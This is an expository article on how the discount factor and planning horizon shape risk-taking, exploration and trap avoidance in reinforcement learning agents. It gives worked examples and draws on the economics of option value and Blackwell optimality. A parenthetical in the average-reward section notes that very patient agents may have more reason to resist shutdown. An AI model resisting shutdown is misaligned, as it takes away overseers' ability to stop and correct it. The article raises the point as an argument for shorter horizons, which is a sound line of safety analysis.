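# How the Planning Horizon Shapes Caution and Trap Avoidance in Learning Agents

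## Horizons, discount factors and traps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step the agent acts, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A reward that arrives in a million steps might count as much as one that arrives now, or hardly at all. Designers usually set how much later rewards count with a single number, the discount factor. The further ahead rewards count, the longer the agent's horizon.

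An agent's planning horizon affects how cautious it is. An agent that considers only the next few hundred steps treats permanent damage as no worse than damage that lasts that long, whereas for an agent with a very long horizon, permanent damage can outweigh almost any gain. But a long horizon also makes information more valuable, because the agent has more time to use what it learns, and learning requires trying actions whose effects it does not yet know. Researchers disagree about how to set the horizon. Most of what they know comes from theorems about idealised agents, with some from experiments in small simulated worlds.

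### Agents and their environments

The usual mathematical model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state (or for each action in a state), and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state after the agent acts. For a cleaning robot, a state might be its position and battery charge, and an action might be a move to the next room. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, so how the robot came to be in the hallway with a half-empty battery doesn't affect what happens next.

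A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent that knew all the transition probabilities and rewards could in principle compute the best policy before acting. A learning agent does not know them, so its policy has to depend on its whole history, which is its only evidence about the environment.

This ignorance creates the tension between exploration and exploitation. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), illustrates it with a row of slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates. The player can pull the arm with the best average so far (exploitation) or the arm whose average is least certain (exploration). Too little exploration can leave the player on a mediocre machine forever, while too much wastes pulls on bad ones. Still, any single bad pull does little harm, because it uses up only one pull and leaves the machines unchanged.

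### How far ahead rewards count

With a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. The discounted value of a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is

(1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …).

The factor 1 − γ in front makes the weights add up to 1, so an agent that receives a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away has about 0.004%. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent with such weights behaves as if it had a chance of 1 − γ of dying at every step and did not care what happened after its death. At γ = 0.99, that chance is 1% per step, which gives an expected life of 100 steps.

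The weights shrink but never reach zero, so strictly speaking the agent's horizon is infinite. To say how far it looks in practice, one has to choose a share of the total weight small enough to ignore. Call that share ε. The effective horizon is then the smallest number of steps H after which the whole remaining future carries a share of at most ε, a definition that both Leike's thesis and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) use. For constant γ the formula takes two lines. The weight of everything from step H onwards is

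(1 − γ) × (γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + …) = γ^H,

and setting γ^H = ε and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(1/ε) / ln(1/γ).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05 this is 2.996 / 0.01005, or about 298 steps. (The first whole number that meets the condition is 299.)

Many people use a quicker rule, 1/(1 − γ), which gives 100 steps for the same γ. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, note that planning programs that search a tree of possible futures usually set their search depth this way. This rule leaves out the 37% of the weight that falls after step 100. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, sets the horizon at the point where half the weight remains, which comes even sooner.

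| γ | Half the weight is past | 1/(1 − γ) | 95% of the weight is past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 steps | 10 steps | 28.4 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 100 steps | 298 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,994 steps |

For γ near 1, ln(1/γ) is almost equal to 1 − γ, so the columns keep nearly constant proportions. A small increase in γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the agent look about ten times as far ahead under any of the conventions.

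Leike shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores everything beyond its effective horizon misjudges the value of a policy by at most ε. The same bound limits how much a distant disaster can affect the agent's choices. At γ = 0.99, losing all reward from step 299 onwards reduces the agent's value by at most 5% of the largest value it could have.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tracks AI progress using a "time horizon", the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. This is a different quantity from an agent's planning horizon.

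### End dates and sliding windows

A discount factor is one way to limit how much future rewards count. A designer could instead fix a final step m, counting every reward up to that step in full and ignoring later ones. Or the agent could look a fixed number of steps ahead of its current position, as chess programs often do, so that the horizon moves forward with each step.

A small game from Lattimore and Hutter shows how an agent with a short planning window that moves forward at each step can postpone a reward forever. At each step the agent can wait, which gives no reward, or collect a single reward and end the game. The reward is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one step of waiting, 3/4 after two, and so on towards 1. An agent with a two-step window compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits. It then compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. Because it always plans to collect at the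 next step, it never collects and ends up with no reward.

An agent with a fixed end date does cash in, at the last moment that counts. Its plan never changes, because the end date stays the same as the agent approaches it. But somebody has to know the date in advance, and Hutter points out that people often decide how long to run a system only after seeing how well it performs. Pushing the date back without limit doesn't help either, because the moment for cashing in moves back with it, and an agent with no end date waits forever.

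With a constant γ, the agent weighs growth against delay and eventually stops waiting. At γ = 0.99 it waits eight steps and takes 9/10, though waiting a ninth step would be equally good. It also never reverses its own plans. Lattimore and Hutter prove, extending a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz, that constant-factor discounting is the only scheme that guarantees this when weights depend only on the delay. Schemes whose weights also change with the agent's age can have the same consistency.

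That is a good reason for γ's popularity, but it doesn't help with choosing a value. Hutter observes that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far from enough for chess.

An agent also doesn't need to plan with the same horizon that others use to judge it. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the evaluation horizon, which is part of the problem and which the designer cannot change, from the planning horizon, which is a setting of the planning program. The owner of a warehouse robot may care about a year's work while the robot's planner looks ten minutes ahead. If the planner's model of the warehouse were perfect, the only reason to prefer the shorter planning horizon would be to save computation.

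### Traps and regret

Theorists judge how well an agent learns by comparing it with a reference policy, usually the best policy for the environment it is actually in. The agent's regret is how much less reward it earns than that policy. An agent that falls short by 0.2 at every step has a regret of 0.2m after m steps. This regret is linear, so the average loss per step stays at 0.2. If regret grows more slowly than m, the average loss shrinks towards zero. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, treats this sublinear growth as the formal meaning of "the agent learns the environment".

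With slot machines, a player can easily achieve sublinear regret. Suppose one machine always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. The player tries one machine, stays with it if it pays 1, and switches permanently if it pays 0. The regret is at most 1, however long the game lasts.

A trap is a state in which the agent permanently loses some long-run value, so its regret grows at least linearly. The loss can be partial, as when a robot burns out a motor and works at 80% of its former speed for the rest of its life. Kosoy's formal test compares the best value still attainable after each action as γ approaches 1, the limit that also underlies Blackwell optimality (being optimal for every γ close enough to 1). An action leads into a trap if it lowers this value below what another action would have preserved.

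Kosoy's example has two states and two actions, a and b. As long as the agent takes action a, it stays where it is and receives a reward of 1 at each step. If it ever takes b, it moves to the other state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. A second possible environment swaps the roles of a and b, and the agent does not know which of the two environments it is in. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this kind of problem "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, and Leike credits a version of it to earlier work by Hutter.

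No learner can do well in both environments. Before its first action, the learner has seen nothing that could tell them apart, so it takes b with the same probability p in each. Where b is fatal, the learner falls into the trap at once with probability p and then loses 1 at every step, so its expected regret over m steps is at least p × m. Where a is fatal, its expected regret is at least (1 − p) × m. These two bounds add up to m, so in at least one of the environments the learner's expected regret is at least m/2, which grows linearly with m.

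A learner that always starts with action a has no regret in one environment and the maximum in the other. One that chooses its first action by coin flip has an expected regret of half the maximum in both. Neither more computing power nor a longer horizon would help, because a learner that starts with a with probability p has a discounted regret of at least p in one environment and 1 − p in the other, for every value of γ.

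The example is difficult because the action that would tell the learner where it is could also be the dangerous one. If the learner takes a and receives 1, it knows where it is and can collect reward forever. If a is dangerous, the learner finds out by running into the danger. The slot machine player, by contrast, could choose wrongly once and still recover.

Real agents are never this ignorant, and a sensible one would start with some belief about which action is dangerous, but it can still fall into a trap if that belief is wrong. An agent that gives 99% probability to b being fatal will take a, and will lose everything if it is in the environment where a is fatal. Kosoy concludes that avoiding traps requires prior knowledge of the environment, which a person can either write into the agent or supply along the way as an adviser (Plaut and colleagues use the term "mentor").

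### Resets and reachability

Most of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty, in one of two ways.

One approach is to divide time into episodes and return the environment to its starting state after each. In Heaven or Hell with episodes of 100 steps, a learner that picks the fatal action loses at most 100, starts afresh and never makes that mistake again, so its regret stops growing. This requires somebody to do the resetting, and fatal mistakes during training must not matter. Kosoy notes that algorithms which explore at random eventually enter every trap they come across. That is harmless in a video game but can be dangerous in surgery or with a spacecraft.

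A variant without physical resets compares the agent's performance in each episode with the best it could do from the state it has already reached. By this measure, an agent in Hell performs perfectly because all actions there are equally good. Plaut and colleagues object that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

Agents can be trained with resets in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. Kosoy objects that a simulation does not reflect all the intricacies of the physical world, and Plaut and colleagues add that sufficiently general agents will meet situations in use that their training did not cover. How serious this is depends on how often an agent's ordinary behaviour risks something irreversible, because small risks add up. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling into a trap at each step has about a 9.5% chance of being caught within 100 steps.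 Over 10,000 steps without a reset, the chance is above 99.99%.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured this effect in simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm learns to push an object across a table and cannot retrieve it if it falls off the edge. As the researchers moved the goal closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended permanently stuck rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for agents without resets but stayed at zero for agents with resets. When the researchers added a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table just as often but no run ended stuck. This shows that irreversibility caused the failures, rather than the difficulty of pushing. It is harder to tell how much caution contributed to the zero for agents with resets, since a reset would also put back a fallen object.

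In another of their tasks, a strong force pulls a moving robot into a sink. An agent that plans with a learned world model eventually found a safe route by crossing the sink at high speed, but it got caught while exploring. An agent with a single physical body might not have been able to finish exploring.

The other way to avoid the difficulty is to assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning that for any pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other in finite expected time. Ergodicity, a stricter condition, requires in Leike's definition that every policy does this, so even an agent acting at random would eventually return to any state it left. Under either assumption there are no traps, so a patient learner can try everything.

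This assumption is false in the real world, where some events are irreversible. Hutter gives the example of losing an arm, and *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), which calls its own ergodicity condition "quite restrictive", gives the example of a destroyed robot. The assumption may still fairly describe a smaller setting, such as a board game that restarts or a thermostat in a sturdy building, and the theorems apply there as they stand.

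But even where every state is reachable, the assumption doesn't account for how long it takes to return. Suppose a mistake costs an agent all its reward for 1,000 steps, after which everything is as it was. An agent with γ = 0.9999 loses less than 10% of its future discounted reward. An agent with γ = 0.99 loses more than 99.99%, so by its own measure the mistake is almost as bad as falling into Hell. A quasi-trap is a state like this, which the agent can leave only after a time that is long compared with its horizon. A communicating environment can contain many quasi-traps.

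## How a longer horizon changes what a learner will risk

A longer horizon can make an agent more cautious, make it more willing to take risks, or have no effect, depending on the situation. A few small decision problems are enough to show when each happens.

Suppose an agent always has a safe action that gives a reward of 1 per step, and let H = 1/(1 − γ). For simplicity, we drop the factor 1 − γ from the discounted value. Taking the safe action forever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = H, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The rewards after the present step are worth γH, which equals H − 1.

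The agent knows the payoffs and the odds, and it chooses whatever gives the highest expected total, with no further dislike of risk. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) surveys agents of this kind, which start from a prior, a set of probabilities over the worlds they might be in. Under the best policy, such a learner values an action for both its reward and what the learner finds out by taking it.

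### Traps with known odds

Take a trap that the agent can see. One action pays 5 immediately and 0 at every later step, whatever the agent does. Its total value is 5, against H for staying safe, so the agent refuses when H is more than 5, which means γ above 0.8. Postponing the trap doesn't help, since playing safe for a while and then taking the 5 is worth a weighted average of H and 5. (In this environment 0.8 is the Blackwell threshold, above which the best choice stays the same all the way to γ = 1.)

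However, the agent will still enter the trap if the reward is large enough. An agent with H = 1,000 turns down a reward of 5 or 900, but accepts 1,001.

Most real dangers are less certain. Suppose a risky action pays 1.1, a raise of 10% over the safe one, but each use springs a permanent trap with probability p. The agent still collects its 1.1 on the step that traps it. If V is the value of always taking the risky action, then

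V = 1.1 + γ(1 − p)V,

because after each step the agent faces the same choice again with probability 1 − p and otherwise gets nothing. So V = 1.1 / (1 − γ + γp), and this is more than H when

p < 0.1(1 − γ)/γ.

The limit is about 0.011 at γ = 0.9, 0.001 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.999. The same condition is p × (H − 1) < 0.1, which means the expected loss of future reward has to be smaller than the raise. Each tenfold increase in the horizon cuts the acceptable risk per step to roughly a tenth.

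An agent with a longer horizon is more cautious per step, but it also takes the risk more times within the period it cares about, so its total risk over that period is almost as high. At the largest per-step risk each will accept, an agent with H = 10 has a 10.6% chance of falling into the trap within 10 steps, and an agent with H = 1,000 has a 9.5% chance within 1,000 steps. If the agent with H = 1,000 runs for 10,000 steps, its chance of falling in is 63%, and if it never stops, it eventually falls in with probability 1. As long as γ is below 1, the agent will accept some positive risk of permanent ruin at every step for a 10% increase in reward.

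### Reversible trials

Now replace the trap with an ordinary disappointment. An untested action pays 1.5 forever with probability q. Otherwise it pays nothing this once, and the agent goes back to the safe action at the next step. One try settles which it is. Trying is worth

q × 1.5H + (1 − q)(H − 1),

and this exceeds H when q > 1/(1 + 0.5H). With H = 10 the agent needs a chance of success of at least 0.167. With H = 100 it needs only 0.020, because a failure still costs one step's pay while a success now pays an extra 0.5 for ten times as long.

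Here the longer horizon produces more exploration. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes the same general conflict between discounting, which pushes an agent towards rewards it can get soon, and exploration, which sacrifices reward at first but may find better rewards later.

An agent that follows this rule can also stop exploring permanently. Once its estimate of q drops below the threshold, it has no reason to try again, and without trying, it may never revise the estimate. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.9 in which the best policy for the agent's prior must explore early. If the agent has explored at step 100 or later, further exploration is so unlikely to help that it isn't worth the reward the agent would give up. Stopping is then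 optimal under the agent's beliefs, even though it might be missing something good.

### An irreversible gamble

In the next problem, the agent can stay with the safe action or make a single leap whose outcome is permanent. After the leap, it receives 1.5 per step with probability q and 0 per step otherwise. Over a horizon of H steps, the leap is worth q × 1.5H and the safe action is worth H. The H cancels, so the agent leaps whenever q is above 2/3, however long the horizon is.

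A longer horizon makes Hell worse and Heaven better in the same proportion, so the agent makes the same choice whether it looks ten steps ahead or ten million. At q = 0.7 the leap is worth 1.05H, so at every discount factor an agent that maximises expected reward accepts a 30% chance of permanent ruin for an average gain of 5%.

*Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) gives a version with a worse downside. The safe action gives a reward of c per step. The risky action gives no reward on the first step, then leads either to a reward of 1 per step forever, with probability μ, or to a loss of L per step forever. An agent that averages over its beliefs takes the risky action when c is less than γ(μ − (1 − μ)L). The factor γ appears only because the risky action's first step has no reward, and its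 effect vanishes as γ approaches 1.

They compare this agent with one that judges each action by a low quantile of its beliefs about how the action will do, such as the tenth percentile. At that percentile, the agent refuses the leap whenever the bad outcome has a probability of at least 10%. This is real caution that comes from how the agent treats uncertainty, and changing γ would not have produced it.

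### Inspecting before the leap

Suppose the agent can investigate first. It keeps q = 0.7, but it may now spend ten steps on an inspection that pays nothing and reveals for certain which way the leap would go. If the news is good it leaps, and if the news is bad it stays with the safe action. The inspection plan is worth

γ¹⁰ × (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1) × H = 1.35γ¹⁰H.

The blind leap is still worth 1.05H. Inspecting is better when γ¹⁰ exceeds 1.05/1.35, or about 0.778, which requires γ above about 0.975 (H of about 40).

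| | Stay safe | Leap blind | Inspect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 105 | 122.1 |
| γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,336.6 |

The agent with γ = 0.9 acts without first checking whether it is safe and ends in ruin 30% of the time, while the agent with γ = 0.99 never does. Both have the same beliefs and the same attitude to risk, but they discount future rewards differently. Ten steps without reward take up most of the total discount weight at γ = 0.9 and less than a tenth of it at γ = 0.99.

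With slightly worse odds, inspection makes the agent more adventurous rather than less. At q = 0.6, no agent takes the irreversible step without inspecting first. A short-sighted agent always stays with the safe action, whereas one with γ above about 0.974 inspects and then takes the irreversible step 60% of the time.

The inspection also has to be safe. If it had its own chance r of springing a permanent trap, its value would be multiplied by 1 − r. Even an agent with an unlimited horizon would then prefer it to the blind leap only if r were below 2/9. A longer horizon doesn't reduce this risk, because the trap is permanent.

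### One-off and lasting effects

The results so far fit on one small table.

| | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single payment that buys permanent ruin | over 10 | over 100 | over 1,000 |
| Largest trap risk per step for a 10% raise | 1 in 90 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 9,990 |
| Smallest chance of success that justifies a reversible trial | 0.167 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Smallest chance of success that justifies a blind irreversible leap | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
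| Choice at q = 0.7 when the agent can inspect | leaps blind | inspects | inspects |

The horizon H determines how much lasting effects count relative to one-off effects. A lasting change of 1 per step is worth as much as a one-off change of H. A longer horizon therefore favours caution when the agent would risk a lasting loss for a one-off gain, and exploration when it would accept a one-off loss for a possible lasting gain. In the blind leap, both the possible gain and the possible loss are lasting, so H cancels out of the comparison. H matters again when the agent can accept a one-off loss to learn which of two lasting outcomes it faces.

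Economists reached the last of these points in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied irreversible choices, such as whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forest. Planners usually replaced each uncertain benefit with its expected value and approved the project if the total was positive. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even for a risk-neutral planner. This method leaves out the benefit of keeping the forest for now and deciding later with better information.

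Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the missing value as the expected value of choosing after the facts are known minus the value of choosing now based on averages. This difference is never negative. In the inspection problem, choosing after inspection is worth 1.35 per step on average (1.5 if the leap is good, 1 if it isn't), and choosing now is worth 1.05. The information is therefore worth 0.3 per step for the rest of the agent's life, before subtracting what the agent loses by waiting.

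The economic literature has two names for values of this kind. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains why the two values differ, extending Mensink and Requate's earlier correction of Fisher, who had argued that they were equivalent. The quasi-option value is what learning adds once the agent has decided to wait, which is 27.1 in the inspection problem at γ = 0.99. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is what the agent gains overall from being able to wait, compared with having to choose now or never. It is only 17.1, because waiting ten steps reduces the value by 10.0. At γ = 0.9 the information is still worth about 1.0, but waiting would reduce the value by 6.8, so the agent does not wait and the overall gain is zero. The horizon therefore largely determines whether information about an irreversible choice is worth waiting for.

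The economic result has limits. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses that delay is useless if it doesn't resolve any uncertainty, as is the case for an agent that has no way to learn about a risk before taking it. The chapter also points out that waiting can itself do irreversible damage, and gives climate change as an example. The original theorems cover only either-or choices or benefits that grow linearly. In 2002, it was still in dispute whether the prospect of learning also makes people commit less when they can choose how much to commit. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argued that it usually does, with a few exceptions that they consider special.

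### Quasi-traps

So far every mistake has been either permanent or over in one step. Quasi-traps lie in between. To see how much risk of one an agent will accept, go back to the action that pays 1.1, but let the trap release the agent after 1,000 steps without pay. The same calculation as before gives a limit of

p < 0.1 / [(H − 1)(1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰)].

| H | Acceptable risk per step, permanent trap | Acceptable risk per step, 1,000-step trap |
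|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 90 |
| 100 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 990 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 9,990 | 1 in 6,317 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 99,990 | 1 in 9,516 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 999,990 | 1 in 9,950 |

At the short horizons the two columns are the same, so the agent is as careful about the mistake as it would be about a permanent trap. Once the horizon is well beyond 1,000 steps, the agent treats the mistake as an ordinary loss of 1,000 units. Looking further ahead then makes it more careful about the permanent trap but not about the mistake.

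A loss that would be catastrophic over a short horizon can therefore be tolerable over a longer one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) presents an algorithm based on this idea. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. How bad it can get depends on how far the input is from what the agent has already learned. A single loss of 1,000 cancels the most the agent could earn in 1,000 rounds, but only a tenth of a percent of what it could earn in a million. The agent experiments only within a certain distance of familiar inputs, and that distance grows as the natural logarithm of T, from 6.9 for a thousand rounds to 13.8 for a million.

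Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that this depends on their model, in which every error can be repaired if T is large enough. With true traps, more time would not make the experiments worth the risk.

### Cheap and expensive uncertainty

Many learning algorithms follow optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent assumes that an option it hasn't tested is as good as it could plausibly be, and tries it. If the reward is lower than expected, the agent moves on. This works well when the effects of a trial can be reversed. Liaw and Plaut object that optimism relies on later gains to make up for early mistakes, and an agent in a trap has no later gains.

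In informal notes, Kosoy has proposed a more discriminating rule, under which an agent is optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss of reward and pessimistic about uncertainty that would take a large loss to resolve. Trying an untested action that might waste one step risks only a small loss. Trying an action that might be fatal risks a large one, but the loss is small if a ten-step inspection can show whether the action is safe. Quasi-traps also count as large losses if escaping takes long enough. The agent has to compare the loss with the future it cares about, so whether a loss counts as small depends partly on the horizon. Ten steps without reward are a large loss at H = 10 and a small one at H = 1,000.

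Another example from Song and colleagues shows that pessimism about everything would also go wrong. A safe action gives a reward of c per step. A probe takes one step, gives no reward, and reveals whether a better option exists. If it doesn't, the agent can return to the safe action. An agent that always judges actions by a low quantile of its beliefs never probes, so it never gets the evidence that would change those beliefs. Song and colleagues call this a self-confirming trap. A longer horizon increases the reward the agent misses but doesn't make it probe. If the better option exists, c is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the agent gets a discounted total of 5 when it could have had 8.1. At γ = 0.99, it gets 50 when it could have had 98.

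Kosoy offers the rule as an approximation, and its results sometimes differ from those of the expected-value calculations above. When q is 0.7 and no inspection is available, the calculation favours the leap, but under the rule the agent stays put, giving up 5% of its average reward to avoid a 30% chance of ruin. Many people would prefer the rule's choice here. One reason to use an approximation is that, by Kosoy's account, computing the exact best policy is NP-hard when there are traps, so no efficient general method is known. To apply the rule, Kosoy suggests starting with actions already known to be safe and adding others as the agent learns that they are safe too.

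### Where the odds come from

The agents in these calculations all know their odds, but a learner that starts with no knowledge does not. This ignorance is most of the difficulty with irreversible choices. In the blind leap, the right choice depends on whether q is above 2/3, and the learner has no way to know that, just as Kosoy's learner has no way to tell its two unlabelled actions apart.

The agent could estimate the repeated small risk p from experience, but only by taking that risk for about thirty times its horizon. To be 95% confident that p is below its limit L before adopting the risky action, it would need about 3/L trials without an accident. That is about 30,000 trials for an agent with H = 1,000, and about 30H for any other long horizon, because L is inversely proportional to H. If the risk was too high, the agent would probably fall into the trap during these trials.

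## The view that an agent should plan as far ahead as possible

Agents with longer horizons tolerate less risk of permanent ruin. One natural response is to make the horizon as long as possible by setting the discount factor γ as close to 1 as practical.

The main argument for planning as far ahead as possible is that any discount factor γ below 1 sets an arbitrary time after which disasters hardly count. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and can take a single extra reward of 1, but doing so makes it permanently lose all reward after some delay. With γ = 0.999, it takes the extra reward if the loss begins more than about 6,900 steps away. With γ = 0.999999, the threshold is about 13.8 million steps. A designer who would object to the disaster at step 5,000 has no obvious reason to accept it at step 7,000.

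Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a distant reward instead of a distant disaster. An agent can stay where it is for a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk D steps without reward to a place that gives 1 per step forever. The agent walks only when γ^D is greater than ε. With ε = 0.01, this requires γ above 0.955 for D = 100 and above 0.9954 for D = 1,000. Denis observes that people typically give no reason for their choice of γ and most often set it around 0.9. At that value the agent stays where it is in both cases, and its long-run reward per step is a hundredth of what it could have been.

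Researchers usually call an agent myopic only when γ is 0. Denis calls an agent myopic whenever γ is too low to produce the best long-run policy. On this view, a low γ is a mistake about what the designer wants. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, ask whether it is ethical to keep running a policy that is suboptimal because somebody specified the wrong criterion.

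### Policies that stay optimal

In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell gave "best in the long run" a precise meaning. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. If 0.9999 and 0.99999 are both close enough, such a policy is optimal for both, so a designer who has it doesn't need to choose between them.

Every environment with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the proof. Take a policy that assigns one action to each state. Let r be the list of rewards it earns in each state and P the table of its transition probabilities. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, so the list of values v satisfies

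v = r + γPv.

With n states, this is a set of n linear equations in n unknowns. Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving such equations, gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between the values of two policies is then also a ratio of polynomials, which is zero only where its numerator is zero. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so as γ rises from 0 to 1, the two policies either have the same value throughout or their values cross finitely many times. Since there are finitely many such policies, there is a last crossing at some γ below 1, after which their ranking doesn't change.

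The ranking can change more than once before the last crossing. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which the agent chooses one of three options and earns nothing more after it ends.

| Option | Rewards, step by step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² |
| C | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² |

When γ is below 1/4, A is best because the 6 in option B comes too late to matter. Between 1/4 and 1/2, B is best because the agent gives enough weight to the 6 but not to the loss of 8 that follows. Above 1/2, the loss counts for enough that A is at least as good as any other option, up to γ = 1. So as the agent looks further ahead, its choice gets worse by the long-run standard before it gets better. With more steps, two policies can swap places any number of times, at any discount factors. A designer who finds that the agent behaves the same at 0.9,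 0.99 and 0.999 therefore can't conclude that its behavior will stay the same at higher values.

The proof assumes a finite environment. In Lattimore and Hutter's waiting game, where the reward rises from 1/2 towards 1 as the agent waits, the best time to stop is after 8 steps at γ = 0.99 and after 98 steps at γ = 0.9999. The best stopping time keeps getting later as γ rises, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. A learner can also lack a Blackwell-optimal policy in a finite environment, because its policy depends on which of infinitely many possible histories it has seen. For example, a longer horizon can always justify a few more trials of a slot machine whose payout is unknown. The theorem therefore guarantees a best long-run policy only for an agent that already knows the environment.

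### Average reward

An agent concerned only with the long run could drop γ and maximise the average reward per step over unlimited time, but this average is unaffected by what happens in any finite period. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step and another earns nothing for a million steps and then 1 at every step. Both have an average of 1, so an agent that maximises the average has no reason to prefer the first policy or to avoid a million-step quasi-trap. A Blackwell-optimal agent chooses the first policy because it has a higher discounted value at every γ below 1.

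Even adding up the rewards doesn't always separate two policies. In an example from Dewanto and Gallagher, two policies each collect a total reward of 2 and then end in a state that gives no reward, so both have an average reward of 0. Only the policy that collects its reward sooner is Blackwell-optimal.

A formula shows how the criteria are related. When γ is close to 1, the discounted total of a policy (without the factor 1 − γ in front) is approximately

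g / (1 − γ) + b,

where g is the average reward and b, called the bias, is the total amount by which the policy's rewards run ahead of or behind that average. The remaining terms vanish as γ approaches 1. Since the first term grows without limit, a Blackwell-optimal policy must have the highest possible average. Among policies with that average it must have the highest bias, and the vanishing terms decide any ties that are left.

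This ordering has a consequence that not every designer would welcome. A Blackwell-optimal agent gives up any finite amount of reward for any permanent improvement. It would go a million steps without pay to raise its income from 1 to 1.001 per step. An agent with a constant γ would do this only if 1/(1 − γ) were above about a billion. A Blackwell-optimal policy is right for every sufficiently long horizon, but "sufficiently long" may be much longer than anyone will run the system. (Agents this patient may also have more reason to resist shutdown, which is part of the case for short horizons.)

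Dewanto and Gallagher favour the average criterion for environments in which every policy keeps returning to every state. There, a policy with the best average is automatically Blackwell-optimal, and the designer has no discount factor to tune. But such environments contain no traps, so this argument doesn't help an agent that has to avoid traps.

### How close to 1 the threshold can lie

The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. In the example with three options, it is 3/4. Option A is optimal from 1/2 onwards, but option C ties with it at exactly 3/4, so a planning program run at that value might return C. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier work often overlooked the difference between the threshold and the point from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. The difference matters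 because a designer who knows that the discount factor γ is above the threshold can run any ordinary planning program and be sure the result is Blackwell-optimal.

The threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1, even in a tiny environment. Take the earlier choice between a safe reward of 1 and a reward of 1.1 that carries a probability p of a permanent trap at each use. The safe action is Blackwell-optimal for any p above zero, and the threshold is where

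1/(1 − γ) = 1 + 0.1/p.

The threshold is 101 when p is 1 in 1,000, and 100,001 when p is 1 in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no upper limit on the threshold holds for all environments. Very small differences in reward can also make the threshold arbitrarily high. If an agent can give up one step's reward for a permanent increase of δ per step, the threshold is at 1/(1 − γ) = 1 + 1/δ.

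A bound therefore requires a limit on how finely rewards and probabilities can vary. The usual assumption is that rewards are whole numbers between −W and W and that all probabilities are multiples of 1/M. For an environment with 10 states, rewards between −10 and 10, and probabilities in tenths, Grand-Clément and Petrik's upper bound on 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold is about 10^572.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, lowered this enormously. They proved that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, and this leads to simpler polynomials whose roots cannot lie so close to the limit. Their bound is

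1/(1 − γ) ≤ 1 + 4W × M^(n−1) × B,

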